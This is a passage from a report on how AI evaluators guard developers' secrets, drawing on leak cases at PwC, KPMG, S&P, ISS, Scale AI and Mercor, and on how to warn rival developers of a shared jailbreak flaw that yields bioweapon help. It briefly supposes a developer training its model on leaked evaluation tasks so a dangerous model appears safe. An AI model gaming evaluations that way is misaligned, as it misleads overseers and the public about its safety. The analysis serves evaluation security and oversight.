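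Collins passed confidential information to colleagues in Australia and overseas, and some of them shared it with clients or potential clients. PwC could then offer these companies ways around the law, which took effect on 1 January 2016. The firm earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of one such effort, "Project North America". The scheme put about A$180 million a year in tax at risk.

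PwC eventually gave the Senate the names of 63 current or former partners and staff who had received at least one email containing the secret information. It pointed out that the email had gone to two large distribution groups and did not look like a breach of confidence, so some recipients may have done nothing wrong. But the Tax Practitioners Board (2025), the regulator of tax advisers, found that sharing confidential "intelligence" was widespread in PwC's tax and legal division. Partners repeatedly warned in emails that the information was confidential, and people passed it on anyway. Confidentiality labels like METR's also work only if readers take them seriously.

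The Australian Taxation Office came across the leak while investigating tax avoidance. By April 2016 it had noticed companies trying to get around the new law, and later that year it demanded documents from the four largest accounting firms. PwC held many back by claiming legal privilege on its clients' behalf. (In 2022 a judge found that PwC had wrongly claimed privilege for more than half of about 15,500 documents.) At the end of 2017 the tax office found hints of Collins's breach in the documents it did get. Secrecy rules prevented it from giving the Treasury any details, and in February 2018 Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

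The police reviewed selected documents for about a year and concluded, with the tax office, that there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. The tax office referred the matter to the Tax Practitioners Board in July 2020, and the press reported the leaks in January 2023. In April 2015, when the leaks were already under way, Collins had appeared before a Senate committee beside his superior, Tom Seymour, who assured the senators of his "utmost faith" in the ethics of PwC's staff.

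The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) barred Collins from registering as a tax agent for two years, and the corporate regulator later barred him from financial services for eight, according to Capital Brief's *ASIC slaps ban on former PwC partner Peter-John Collins*. PwC had to train its staff on conflicts of interest and report on its progress twice a year. It suffered far more when a Senate committee published its internal emails in May 2023. Seymour, by then chief executive, stood down within a week, nine partners followed, and the police opened an investigation. Nearly ten years after Collins signed his first agreement, PwC promised to run its government work as a separate business with its own board. The Tax Practitioners Board barred Seymour for four years in 2025.

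A whistleblower has similarly accused KPMG's Australian firm of misusing confidential client data to win audit contracts. In June 2026 the property company Lendlease decided to change its auditor as the corporate regulator began a formal investigation of three KPMG partners, according to The Straits Times' *Lendlease to change auditor as regulator probes KPMG Australia* (2026).

KPMG's lawyers had already looked into the whistleblower's claims. They interviewed 14 partners for half an hour each, and spoke to nobody more junior about an allegation involving a Lendlease board paper (Tse, 2026, *Resigning KPMG GC appeals to ‘benefit of hindsight’ during interview scrutiny*). A parliamentary committee also learned that someone had said "there is no such thing as a Chinese wall". Legal advisers told KPMG that no further action was needed (Tse, 2026, *KPMG legally advised that ‘no further action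 was needed’*).

At the same hearing in August, senators questioned a former partner about photographs she had taken of confidential documents (Santhebennur, 2026, *How the KPMG inquiry tested surprising photo evidence*). Some former partners apologised for the alleged misconduct, while the former chief operating officer, whom the firm had expelled, maintained that she had cooperated with every investigation (Santhebennur, 2026, *Apologies, admissions*). The allegations are unproven, but a firm that wants to know whether its partners misused a client's papers should also ask junior staff, who may have handled the same papers and have less to lose from the answer.

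### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would check

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, inspects a sample of each large firm's audits. It keeps the selection secret beforehand because a firm that knew which audits would be inspected could improve those files and neglect the rest.

KPMG's American firm had done poorly in these inspections for several years. In 2015 it recruited Cynthia Holder, who had led inspections at the PCAOB. Prosecutors said that Holder gave KPMG confidential information about coming inspections while she still worked for the regulator. After she joined KPMG, she had a former colleague at the PCAOB send her more, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

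The PCAOB's staff had a duty of confidentiality, but the prospect of a job at KPMG could give them a reason to break it. A cooling-off period, during which a departing inspector may not work for a firm she has inspected, would have solved only part of the problem. Holder's own knowledge would have gone out of date as the PCAOB chose new audits to inspect, but her former colleague could still have sent her the new lists.

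The scheme lasted until early 2017. KPMG said it learned of the leak from an internal source that February and reported it to the PCAOB and the SEC. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the stolen lists and cheating by its staff on training exams.

In March 2019 a jury convicted David Middendorf, KPMG's head of audit quality, and Jeffrey Wada, a former PCAOB employee, of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it. It acquitted both of conspiring to defraud the United States, Investment Executive reported. Middendorf received a sentence of a year and a day and Wada nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*.

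Courts later threw out all of the convictions. Wire fraud requires the stolen information to be property, as in the OpenSea case. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York decided in *United States v. Blaszczak* that advance knowledge of a planned regulation was not government property. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved that the PCAOB's secrets were property either, the law firm King & Spalding explains, and in December 2023 the appeals court sent the case back for dismissal. *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated* (Jarvis, 2024) reports that by February 2024 a judge had vacated the convictions and the guilty pleas, including those of Holder and three others. The judge also threw out Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, although the *Blaszczak* decision had not affected it.

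The PCAOB's lists resemble an AI evaluator's private test tasks. If a developer hired a researcher from an evaluator, and her former colleagues kept telling her which tasks were coming, the developer could train its model on them, and a dangerous model might appear safe. This would hurt the public more than it would hurt any rival developer. If the evaluator were a government institute, prosecutors might also struggle to show that its testing plans were property. A developer's trade secrets in the institute's files should be easier to protect, since they have obvious commercial value.

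### A tip to two friends and a series of free meals

A company planning a large takeover may ask a credit rating agency in advance how the deal would affect its rating. In March 2016 the paint company Sherwin-Williams asked Standard & Poor's (S&P) about its secret plan to buy a competitor, Valspar. S&P assigned the work to Sebastian Pinto-Thomaz, an analyst who had certified that he followed its rules on insider trading and confidential information, according to the law firm Willkie (2019).

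An S&P analyst leaked confidential news to two friends, who traded on it. The SEC (2018) charged all three men in June 2018, a little over two years after the leak. A jury convicted the analyst in April 2019, and he received 14 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former S&P Analyst Sentenced To More Than One Year In Prison*). The scheme made about $300,000 in profit (SEC, 2020).

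S&P could not have prevented this leak by sharing the takeover plan only with people who needed it, because Pinto-Thomaz needed it for his job. Checks on his own brokerage account, like those banks run, would probably have missed the trades because his friends made them. Regulators investigating a takeover leak at least have a date on which the share price jumped and a list of people who bought beforehand.

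An employee of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) sold secrets for much less. ISS advises large investors on how to vote at companies' shareholder meetings, and its staff could see how its clients were voting. That information helps a proxy solicitor, a firm that gathers votes for one side of a contest, concentrate on the investors it still has to win over. The SEC (2013) found that from about 2007 to early 2012, the employee received meals and event tickets in return for telling a solicitor how more than 100 clients were voting. Lynch (2013) reported that Georgeson, a proxy solicitation firm, confirmed its employees were involved.

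ISS's gift policy did not require employees to report gifts. Other solicitors treated ISS account managers to meals or sports tickets. One manager befriended a solicitor and, after at least two meals, told him in about 2009 how certain clients were voting, according to an SEC order reproduced by the Shareholder Forum (2013). ISS's computer system let its employees look up every institutional client's voting instructions, much as Virtu's shared password let its traders see its customers' trades. The employee could therefore leak the votes of investors he had no reason to deal with.

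A whistleblower told the SEC about the leak of clients' votes from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), according to Katz, Marshall & Banks' *Whistleblower Tip Leads to SEC Enforcement Action against Institutional Shareholder Services*. The law firm represented the whistleblower, so it has reason to emphasise the tip's importance. ISS paid $300,000, less than $3,000 for each client whose votes had leaked, and agreed to hire a compliance consultant.

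### Scale AI after Meta bought a stake

Scale AI supplies developers with data that people have labelled for training AI models. Its customers have included Google, Meta and OpenAI. A customer has to tell Scale what data it wants, which can reveal what it is working on. For example, if Google ordered thousands of difficult chemistry problems, a competitor that knew of the order could guess where Google thought its model was weak.

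In June 2025 Meta paid around $15 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on Meta's most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carried no votes, which limited Meta's formal control over Scale, but Wang presumably already knew a great deal about Scale's customers. Fortune (2025) reported that he also stayed on Scale's board and told employees he would take a few of them with him.

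The other developers feared that Meta would learn about their work. There is no confirmed case of Meta obtaining a rival's secrets through the deal, and some of the reported departures are also less certain than they first appear:

- Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Five unnamed people said that it now planned to leave, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).
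- Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back, according to reports that Fortune relayed.
- OpenAI's finance chief first said that it would keep working with Scale. Within days, a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out, but said that it had begun doing so before Meta's investment and that Scale met only a small fraction of its data needs (Fortune (2025)).

OpenAI's departure is therefore weak evidence that it feared Meta. Google's departure would be stronger evidence, because Google had a lot of work to move and reportedly began talks with Scale's competitors that same week. Google did not wait for a leak, and neither did Coca-Cola when its auditor merged with PepsiCo's.

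A customer that leaves can't take back the secrets it has already shared. A developer can't buy shares in a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, though it could still hire METR's research director. Developers could better protect themselves against the sale of a commercial evaluator, for instance with contracts that require it to delete their data before a competitor buys a stake.

### What did the Mercor breach expose?

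Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor was one of the companies affected. Defences against outsiders are less useful in such an attack because the code arrives inside software the company already trusts.

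Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive company and user data, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. It also confirmed the connection to LiteLLM, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Most important for developers, the attackers may have reached customers' datasets and information about their secret AI projects, but OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* attributes this claim to unconfirmed reports circulating online.

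After the breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company, OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The developers clearly took the danger seriously, but they would probably have responded the same way before knowing whether they had lost anything. Tom's Hardware later linked the breach to unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model. If that is right, the breach harmed at least one customer, though the secret went to outsiders and not, as far as anyone has reported, to a competing developer.

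In August, Australian police charged two men in their early twenties over their alleged roles in TeamPCP, a group accused of inserting malicious code into open-source software. Information Age's *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate* (2026) reports that the affected software may have included LiteLLM. Police say the group potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 login credentials. It allegedly demanded ransoms for not leaking stolen data. If such an attacker published everything taken from a shared supplier, each of its customers could read the others' secrets, even if the attacker had no interest in helping one developer against another.

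### Who found the leaks, and how long did it take?

The table gives the time from the earliest known leak until someone who could act on it found out. For S&P and ISS, the dates give only an upper limit on this time. The KPMG entry refers to the American case.

| Case | Main cause | Time to discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | A senior partner with something to sell | More than 2½ years | The tax office, while investigating tax avoidance |
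| KPMG and the PCAOB | People changing jobs | About 2 years | Someone inside KPMG |
| S&P | An employee tipping friends | At most about 2¼ years | Not clear; the SEC brought charges |
| ISS | Petty bribery | About 5 years or less | A whistleblower, who told the SEC |
| Scale AI | A change of owner | No confirmed leak | – |
| Mercor | An outside attack | Probably weeks | Not clear; security companies alerted police to the wider attack |

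The confirmed insider leaks mostly lasted for years, while Mercor's breach became public within weeks. Malicious code behaves strangely on many computers at once, and security companies are paid to look for it, but an insider's leak can look like ordinary work. Collins emailed colleagues about tax law, and the ISS employee looked up votes, as his job allowed. An evaluator that judged its safety by the number of attacks it had detected could overlook such leaks.

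There is no sign that a firm's own barrier monitoring found any of the insider leaks. Firms sometimes discover their own weaknesses, as Virtu did, but METR learned of its exposed database from an outside researcher.

People who spoke up were more useful than software in the KPMG and ISS cases, but an organisation can't count on them. Dozens of people at PwC received the secret information, and the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee found no evidence that, for years, any colleague or leader objected. The ISS employee kept his tickets for himself, so his colleagues lost nothing by reporting him. At PwC the leak brought in business for the firm, so a partner who complained would have threatened his own income. People did speak up in the American KPMG case, even though that leak helped the firm too. Still, an AI evaluator should worry most about leaks that would please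 a client and help the evaluator win more work.

### Leaks that nobody discovers

These cases can't show how common each cause is, because they include only leaks that someone discovered. If firms had 100 leaks by email and 100 in conversation, and investigators found 30 of the email leaks but only one of the others, email would account for 97% of known leaks but only half of all leaks. Long schemes are also easier to find than single remarks. An ISS employee who had revealed one client's vote once, over dinner, would probably never have appeared in an SEC order.

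The same bias may make internal monitoring look worse than it is. If a firm catches an employee opening the wrong file, it can dismiss her and tell the client privately, so the public may never hear of it. Famous scandals are therefore disproportionately cases where monitoring failed. They show that a leak can continue for years at a large, regulated firm, but not how many leaks such firms prevented.

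Known cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because the leaks that take longest to find are still secret. AI evaluators have had access to several competing developers for only a few years. If someone leaked a secret from METR's pilot in March 2026, and the leak took as long to surface as PwC's, an investigator would find the first hints in late 2028 and the public would learn about it in late 2033.

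## What should an evaluator do with a secret from one developer that matters for safety at another?

Suppose an evaluator is testing developer A's unreleased model and finds a way to phrase requests so that the model gives detailed help with making a biological weapon. The evaluator traces the flaw to the method A used to train the model to refuse such requests. The evaluator also tested developer B's previous model last year, and so knows in confidence that B uses almost the same method. B will release its next model in a week. A's launch is two months away, so A has time to fix the problem quietly.

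Warning B would reveal a test result that A's contract probably makes confidential. If the evaluator stays silent and B's model has the flaw, anyone with an account may soon be able to exploit it. Asking A for permission is awkward too, because A will want to know why the request is urgent, and an honest answer would reveal B's release date.

A good information barrier could hide this problem without solving it. If separate teams tested the two models and never shared their findings, the evaluator would keep its promises, but nobody there would realise that both models might have the same flaw, and B's users would be no safer.

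The evaluator also can't be sure that B's model has the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so an attack that works on A's model may fail on B's.

### Two accounting firms that lost in court

Two American accounting firms once faced a similar choice. One of them spoke, the other stayed silent, and both lost in court.

Consolidata Services ran payrolls for other companies, which sent it the money in advance. The accounting firm Alexander Grant (now Grant Thornton) worked for Consolidata and for many of its customers. In January 1978, Consolidata's president gave the firm a financial statement, and the firm's accountants worked out that the payroll accounts were $150,000 short. They asked Consolidata to tell its customers, but it refused. In February, Consolidata's founder, Joel Wagenheim, asked for time to find the money.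 The next day, without telling him or Consolidata, the accountants began calling the customers they shared with it and advising them to send no more payroll money. Most of these customers cancelled their contracts, and Consolidata closed ten days after the calls. Nobody showed at the trial that Consolidata had missed a payroll before then.

A jury awarded Consolidata $350,000. In *Wagenheim v. Alexander Grant & Co* (1983), the Ohio Court of Appeals agreed that the firm was liable but ordered a new trial on the amount. It held that an accountant's contract with a client includes an implied promise to keep the client's secrets. Although the accountants had told the customers nothing specific about Consolidata's finances, the court thought their advice was at least as bad as full disclosure, because the customers trusted it and lacked the facts to judge the danger themselves.

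Arthur Andersen made the opposite choice. It audited both Fund of Funds, an investment fund, and the companies run by John King that were selling the fund oil, gas and mineral rights. The same partner and manager in Denver led both audits, and they used King's records to check the fund's purchases. King had promised to charge the fund no more than his other customers. By early 1969, Andersen's papers showed that his main company had kept 62% of the fund's payments as profit, compared with 16.8% and 37.8% on sales to two of King's affiliates. Andersen's staff also learned that King had lent a buyer the deposit for a supposedly independent purchase. The fund then used that purchase to justify raising the value of its remaining share.

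Andersen told the fund none of this. When the fund's liquidator sued, Andersen argued that it had to keep King's costs confidential. The jury assessed damages of nearly $81 million. In *Fund of Funds, Ltd. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (1982), a federal judge in New York upheld the jury's findings of fraud and breach of contract. He cited testimony that an auditor with conflicting duties to two clients has three options, none of which Andersen had taken: strongly encourage one client to disclose the information, tell the other that it has relevant information it can't share, or resign from one of the accounts.

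### How far can the two rulings be reconciled?

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Andersen had promised the fund in writing that "any irregularities coming to our attention would be reported to you immediately". It also kept approving the fund's accounts, so its silence made its own reports misleading. Alexander Grant did not make its calls under any such promise, and it acted on a suspicion it had not investigated. The Ohio court said the duty of confidentiality is not absolute. It might have accepted the calls if the firm had first investigated whether Consolidata was defrauding its customers and whether those customers were in immediate danger of large losses. But there was enough evidence that Consolidata could have recovered.

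*Mum's the Word! Or Is It?* (Kennett and Radig, 1989) compares *Fund of Funds* with two other cases. In *Tarasoff*, a California court held that a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill someone had a duty to warn the victim. In *First Federal*, auditors knew that a nearly bankrupt securities dealer, Comark, had mixed its customers' securities with its own and pledged them for loans. They still sent the customers letters implying that the securities were safe. The judge remarked that the auditors "may well have had a duty to disclose" the danger, though he did not have to decide the point. Kennett and Radig conclude that auditors may have to warn identifiable people who are in immediate danger of devastating loss.

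The New York judge treated telling a client that the auditor has relevant information it can't share as an acceptable option, but the Ohio court condemned Alexander Grant for doing something close to that, because it left the customers unable to judge the danger. An evaluator that tells B only to delay its release for reasons it can't discuss would have the same problem. B might ignore the warning, or it might cancel a launch over a flaw it doesn't have.

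Neither ruling would bind a court in a case about AI, but both give an evaluator some guidance. It should check whether B is really exposed before it says anything, and it should not promise every client that it will report everything it learns. If it is also writing a report on B's new model, it can't say it has no serious concerns about the model's refusals. It could withdraw from B's test, but if it did so a week before launch, B would probably guess that something was wrong.

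### Should the evaluator stay silent or ask A first?

American accountants in public practice may not disclose a client's confidential information without the client's "specific consent", under the professional code quoted by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2021). They must still meet professional standards. AICPA's 2026 code also protects secrets that an accountant learns from prospective clients and from people who are not clients.

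An evaluator could defend the same rule by pointing to future tests. Suppose that, with deep access, it finds ten serious flaws a year, and that one other developer shares each flaw. If it stays silent, ten models get fixed. If it warns the other developer and keeps the same access, 20 get fixed. But developers may respond to the warnings by showing the evaluator less. If it then finds only four flaws a year, eight models get fixed, fewer than if it had stayed silent. In this example, warning fixes more models only if the evaluator still finds more than half as many flaws as before. Nobody knows how developers would react, but the risk is serious because they grant access voluntarily.

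Silence about a safety problem can be deadly, as a plane crash in 1974 showed. A TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

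Asking for A's consent avoids a breach of trust, and A often has reasons to agree. A may need a similar warning from B one day, and governments might restrict every developer if someone misused B's model to cause a disaster. A can also warn B directly. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is among developers, so an evaluator could only urge A to use it. Little is publicly known about what the members have shared, or how quickly.

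But A could refuse, as Consolidata did, or take a week to answer. A might even benefit if B had an embarrassing launch. Developers could prevent this by consenting in advance. Each contract could say that if the evaluator finds a severe flaw that other models may share, it will tell the developer of that model at once, wait a fixed time, and then give other developers a limited warning. Developers would sign without knowing whether they would later be in A's position or B's, so each would have a reason to accept fair terms. They should put the terms in writing, and standard wording may not be enough. The Journal of Accountancy warns that many standard nondisclosure agreements have provisions that may conflict with accountants' professional standards.

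Security researchers already work to deadlines like this. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately and publishes the details later, so that the maker has time to fix it but can't ignore the report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it reported under that deadline from 2019 to 2021, though many would have fixed serious flaws without a deadline.

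The method can also work when rivals share a flaw. In June 2017 Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about weaknesses later called Spectre and Meltdown. The companies and their main customers worked on fixes in secret for seven months. The news broke about a week early, partly because outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, whose code is public. If A changed its safeguards in a hurry, outsiders could get a similar hint.

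The evaluator's case is harder because Project Zero found the weaknesses through its own research, not in confidence from one of the chip makers. Project Zero also had months, while an agreement between AI developers would need deadlines of a day or two for the worst flaws. The warning should contain a test that B can run on its own model, without A's scores or training details. Unlike Consolidata's customers, B could then judge the danger for itself.

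### When does leaving out A's name fail?

Aviation has a way to share information about dangers without exposing the people who report them. After the Dulles crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, paid NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts can call them for details, then remove names and other identifying facts before adding the report to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent dangers to people who can correct them.

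The FAA generally doesn't punish a pilot for an accidental violation if she reported it to NASA within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports can't show how common each danger is, because people choose what to report, but one good report may be enough to show that a danger exists.

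This works partly because there are so many pilots and flights. A report about a confusing approach to a busy airport could come from thousands of people. Only four developers took part in METR's pilot exercise. If METR sent one of them a warning about "another developer's model", that developer would have only three to consider. It might then rule out one because it released its model last month and another because it uses a different training method, which would leave only A. If an evaluator has just two clients, each can tell that such a warning is about the other.

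Leaving out technical details protects A better but makes the warning less useful. B needs to know which requests to test, and those requests may reveal how A's safeguards work. The timing can also reveal that the warning concerns A if B knows whose model the evaluator is testing that month. The evaluator could hold several warnings and send them together, but B's model would be on sale by then. Sending the same warning to every client at once would at least stop B from learning anything from who received it.

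An intermediary like NASA would help more if it collected warnings from several evaluators, developers' own staff and academic researchers, because B would then have many more possible sources to consider. The intermediary would need enough expertise to remove revealing details without making the test useless, and it would become an attractive target for hackers.

The evaluator could also look for the flaw in public models. If it appeared in a model that anyone can download, the evaluator could publish a general warning without showing anyone A's results. A might still object that its secret had told the evaluator where to look. A contract that lets the evaluator use A's information only for A's test could prohibit this search, so developers should explicitly allow it. Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle to a warning about a single flaw.

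### Should a government body pass on the warning?

The American testing center and Britain's AI Security Institute work with several rival developers, so either could receive A's secret without giving it to a competitor. An official could ask B to run a particular test without saying where the idea came from. B could not easily guess the source, because the idea could also have come from the government's own researchers or intelligence. Officials may also know whether someone is already trying to exploit the flaw, which would help them judge how urgent it is.

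But neither body can order B to delay its launch, because both depend on voluntary agreements with developers. A might also trust a foreign government even less than it trusts B. An evaluator that works in several countries would therefore need to agree with A in advance on which government it may tell.

Governments may also want to use the flaw. America's National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. By then hackers had obtained the agency's tool, and in 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. A spy agency might also want to exploit a way past an AI model's safeguards. The NSA's director now helps decide which unreleased models the American government examines, so A's concern would be reasonable.

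A public reporting system may not cover the flaw until it has caused harm. California's law on frontier AI lets developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. A weakness that an evaluator finds in a test, before it has caused harm, would probably not count as such an incident.

### What protects an evaluator that breaks its promise?

An evaluator that warned B without A's consent would have little legal protection in 2026. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and a flaw in A's unreleased model is not usually a crime.

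The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not cover telling B directly. It also protects her only from trade-secret claims, so A might still sue for breach of contract. California's law stops frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it does not appear to protect an outside evaluator's staff. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would also protect contractors, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

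Anthropic's stock market listing makes another American rule more relevant. The SEC forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. If a listed developer falsely told investors that its model had passed every safety test, an evaluator's employee who knew the truth could tell the SEC, but the rule would not let her tell a rival developer.

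European law gives evaluators more protection. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act, and it protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers as well as its own employees. Someone is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reports through the proper channels and reasonably believes she has to reveal a secret to expose a violation. But she must suspect a violation, whereas British employment law also covers dangers to health and safety that break no law. British law mainly protects a worker from her own employer, though, so A could still sue the evaluator.

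English courts may also excuse a breach of confidence that protects the public. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man who had killed five people hired a psychiatrist, Henry Egdell, to support the man's application to leave a secure hospital. Egdell concluded that the man was still dangerous. The lawyers withdrew the application and did not pass on the report, so Egdell sent it to the hospital, and a copy went to the government. The Court of Appeal held that Egdell was entitled to disclose the report because the danger to the public outweighed his duty of confidence.

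Egdell's position was close to an evaluator's, since he was an independent expert hired by one side and had learned of a danger that his client wanted to keep private. But he had examined the man himself and told only the people responsible for the man's detention. If A refused consent, an English court would probably be more sympathetic to an evaluator that had confirmed the flaw and reported it to the AI Security Institute than to one that had told B directly.

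## Can a small evaluator build an information barrier that holds, and at what cost to its work?

A large bank can keep its merger advisers and traders apart because they do different jobs, and traders can work without knowing about any merger. An AI evaluator has far fewer people, and many of them need the same rare skills. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff and seven operations staff. If only one researcher at an evaluator knows enough biology to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, either she sees every developer's model or some models won't be properly tested.

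The evaluator often produces a comparison of rival developers, which makes separation even harder because whoever writes it must see several developers' results.

### How people and shares link evaluators to developers

Many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to judge increasingly complex arguments about how developers train models and build safeguards. METR therefore competes directly with those developers for people who can do this work.

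People also move from evaluators to developers. Elizabeth Kelly led the American testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, when it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and she joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no sign that she took OpenAI's secrets. Others start companies that sell to developers. In 2025, three people from Epoch AI, which tests models and tracks AI progress, founded Mechanize, which sells developers simulated tasks for training AI. Someone with access to unreleased models who planned a similar company would have a reason to remember what each developer's models did badly, because she could use it to work out what each might buy.

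Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, briefly became, or nearly became, director of the same American center in April 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. A report in The Hill, cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, dates the removal to four days after he started. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) instead reports that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. The reported reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, not a fear that he would leak anything.

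His replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a research nonprofit, and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) confirmed. The director of the center's parent agency then took over as acting head. The center works with five developers, and its director can presumably see material from all of them, so each departing director may take knowledge of several developers' secrets to another job.

Former employees may also own shares in a developer they now test. Barnes says she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but she had only occasional opportunities, and OpenAI did not let her donate them or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them, so she stood to keep only 20% of any later gain. Anthropic's stock market listing should make it easier for its former staff to sell once any restrictions on early sales end, but OpenAI's shares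 are still unlisted.

### Twenty researchers and four developers

Suppose an evaluator has 20 researchers and tests unreleased models from four developers. If everyone sees everything, there are 20 × 4 = 80 exposures, where an exposure is one person knowing one developer's secrets. Any of the 20 could then carry a secret from one developer to another.

The evaluator then forms four teams of four, one for each developer, and lets the other four researchers, all senior, see everything. The teams account for 16 exposures and the senior researchers for 4 × 4 = 16, for a total of 32. The number of people who know more than one developer's secrets falls from 20 to 4.

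That 80% fall overstates the improvement, because the four seniors probably have the most opportunities to leak. They write the comparisons and negotiate with each developer for access to its next model. A developer may ask them how its model compares with the others, or why they want to see a particular part of its training. Suppose each senior is five times as likely as an ordinary researcher to leak information between developers. When everyone saw everything, the total risk was 16 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 36 units. With separate teams, only the seniors can still leak between developers, so the total is 20 units, a fall of 44%.

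Separation also leaves fewer people for an urgent test. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. In that time, an undivided evaluator with 20 people could put in 60 person-days of work. One team and the four seniors could put in 24, and only if the seniors dropped everything else. The other 12 researchers could still develop test methods or study public models, but they couldn't help test the model that was about to come out.

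Four teams of five with no shared seniors would have only 20 exposures, and nobody would know more than one developer's secrets. But nobody could write a comparison. As a compromise, the evaluator could put 18 researchers in the four teams and have the other two write the comparisons. These two would see the results of an agreed set of tests, but not the models' architecture or training methods. That would make 18 + 2 × 4 = 26 exposures, eight of them to results alone. Each team's leader would negotiate with only one developer.

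### What does each remedy stop?

Splitting up the researchers is only one of the available remedies.

| Remedy | Leak it stops | Leak it misses | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Colleagues seeing or overhearing another team's work | Anything that shared seniors know | Fewer specialists for each test |
| Work at the developer's offices | Files leaving the building; theft from the evaluator's servers | What researchers remember | Less help from colleagues; the developer may watch the tests |
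| Clean team | Use of one developer's secrets in dealings with another | Careless remarks by its members | Those who know most can't advise developers |
| Secure enclave | Theft of the model or of private tests | Results the evaluator reads | Slow preparation; little room to improvise |
| Trading ban | Trades and bets by staff | Tips to friends; leaks to rivals | Almost none |
| Divestment | Leaks meant to raise the value of one's own shares | Leaks from carelessness or loyalty | Loss of experts who can't sell |
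| Cooling-off period | Fresh secrets moving to a new employer | Know-how; contact with former colleagues | Fewer recruits, or months of paid leave |
| One evaluator per developer | Leaks between clients of the same evaluator | Staff who change evaluators | No direct comparison; dependence on one client |

The two people who write comparisons in the example would be a clean team. They would stay out of negotiations with developers, and perhaps out of new tests until the models they had compared were public. They also couldn't call a developer about an odd result, so they would have to ask the team that ran the test, which might defend its own work. They could still leak information through a careless remark.

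If evaluators work at the developer's offices, the files can stay there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving evaluators monitored company devices, or showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the team. Charnock and colleagues list further controls from other industries, such as document rooms, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Under such rules, METR could not have put a developer's data in the wrong database.

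Tlaie and Farrell compared the options in 2025 and called on-site evaluation "preferred but currently unfeasible". METR has since sent researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI, so short visits are feasible. But a developer that supplies the laptop may be able to watch the evaluator work and learn its private tests. Brundage and colleagues say the test environment should prevent this. On-site work also takes up the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues say that few of the developer's staff may know how to run such safeguards, and those who do may be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each visit.

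Locked rooms don't stop a researcher from remembering what she saw. If she visits Anthropic in March and OpenAI in July, she arrives at OpenAI knowing what she learned at Anthropic.

### Secure enclaves

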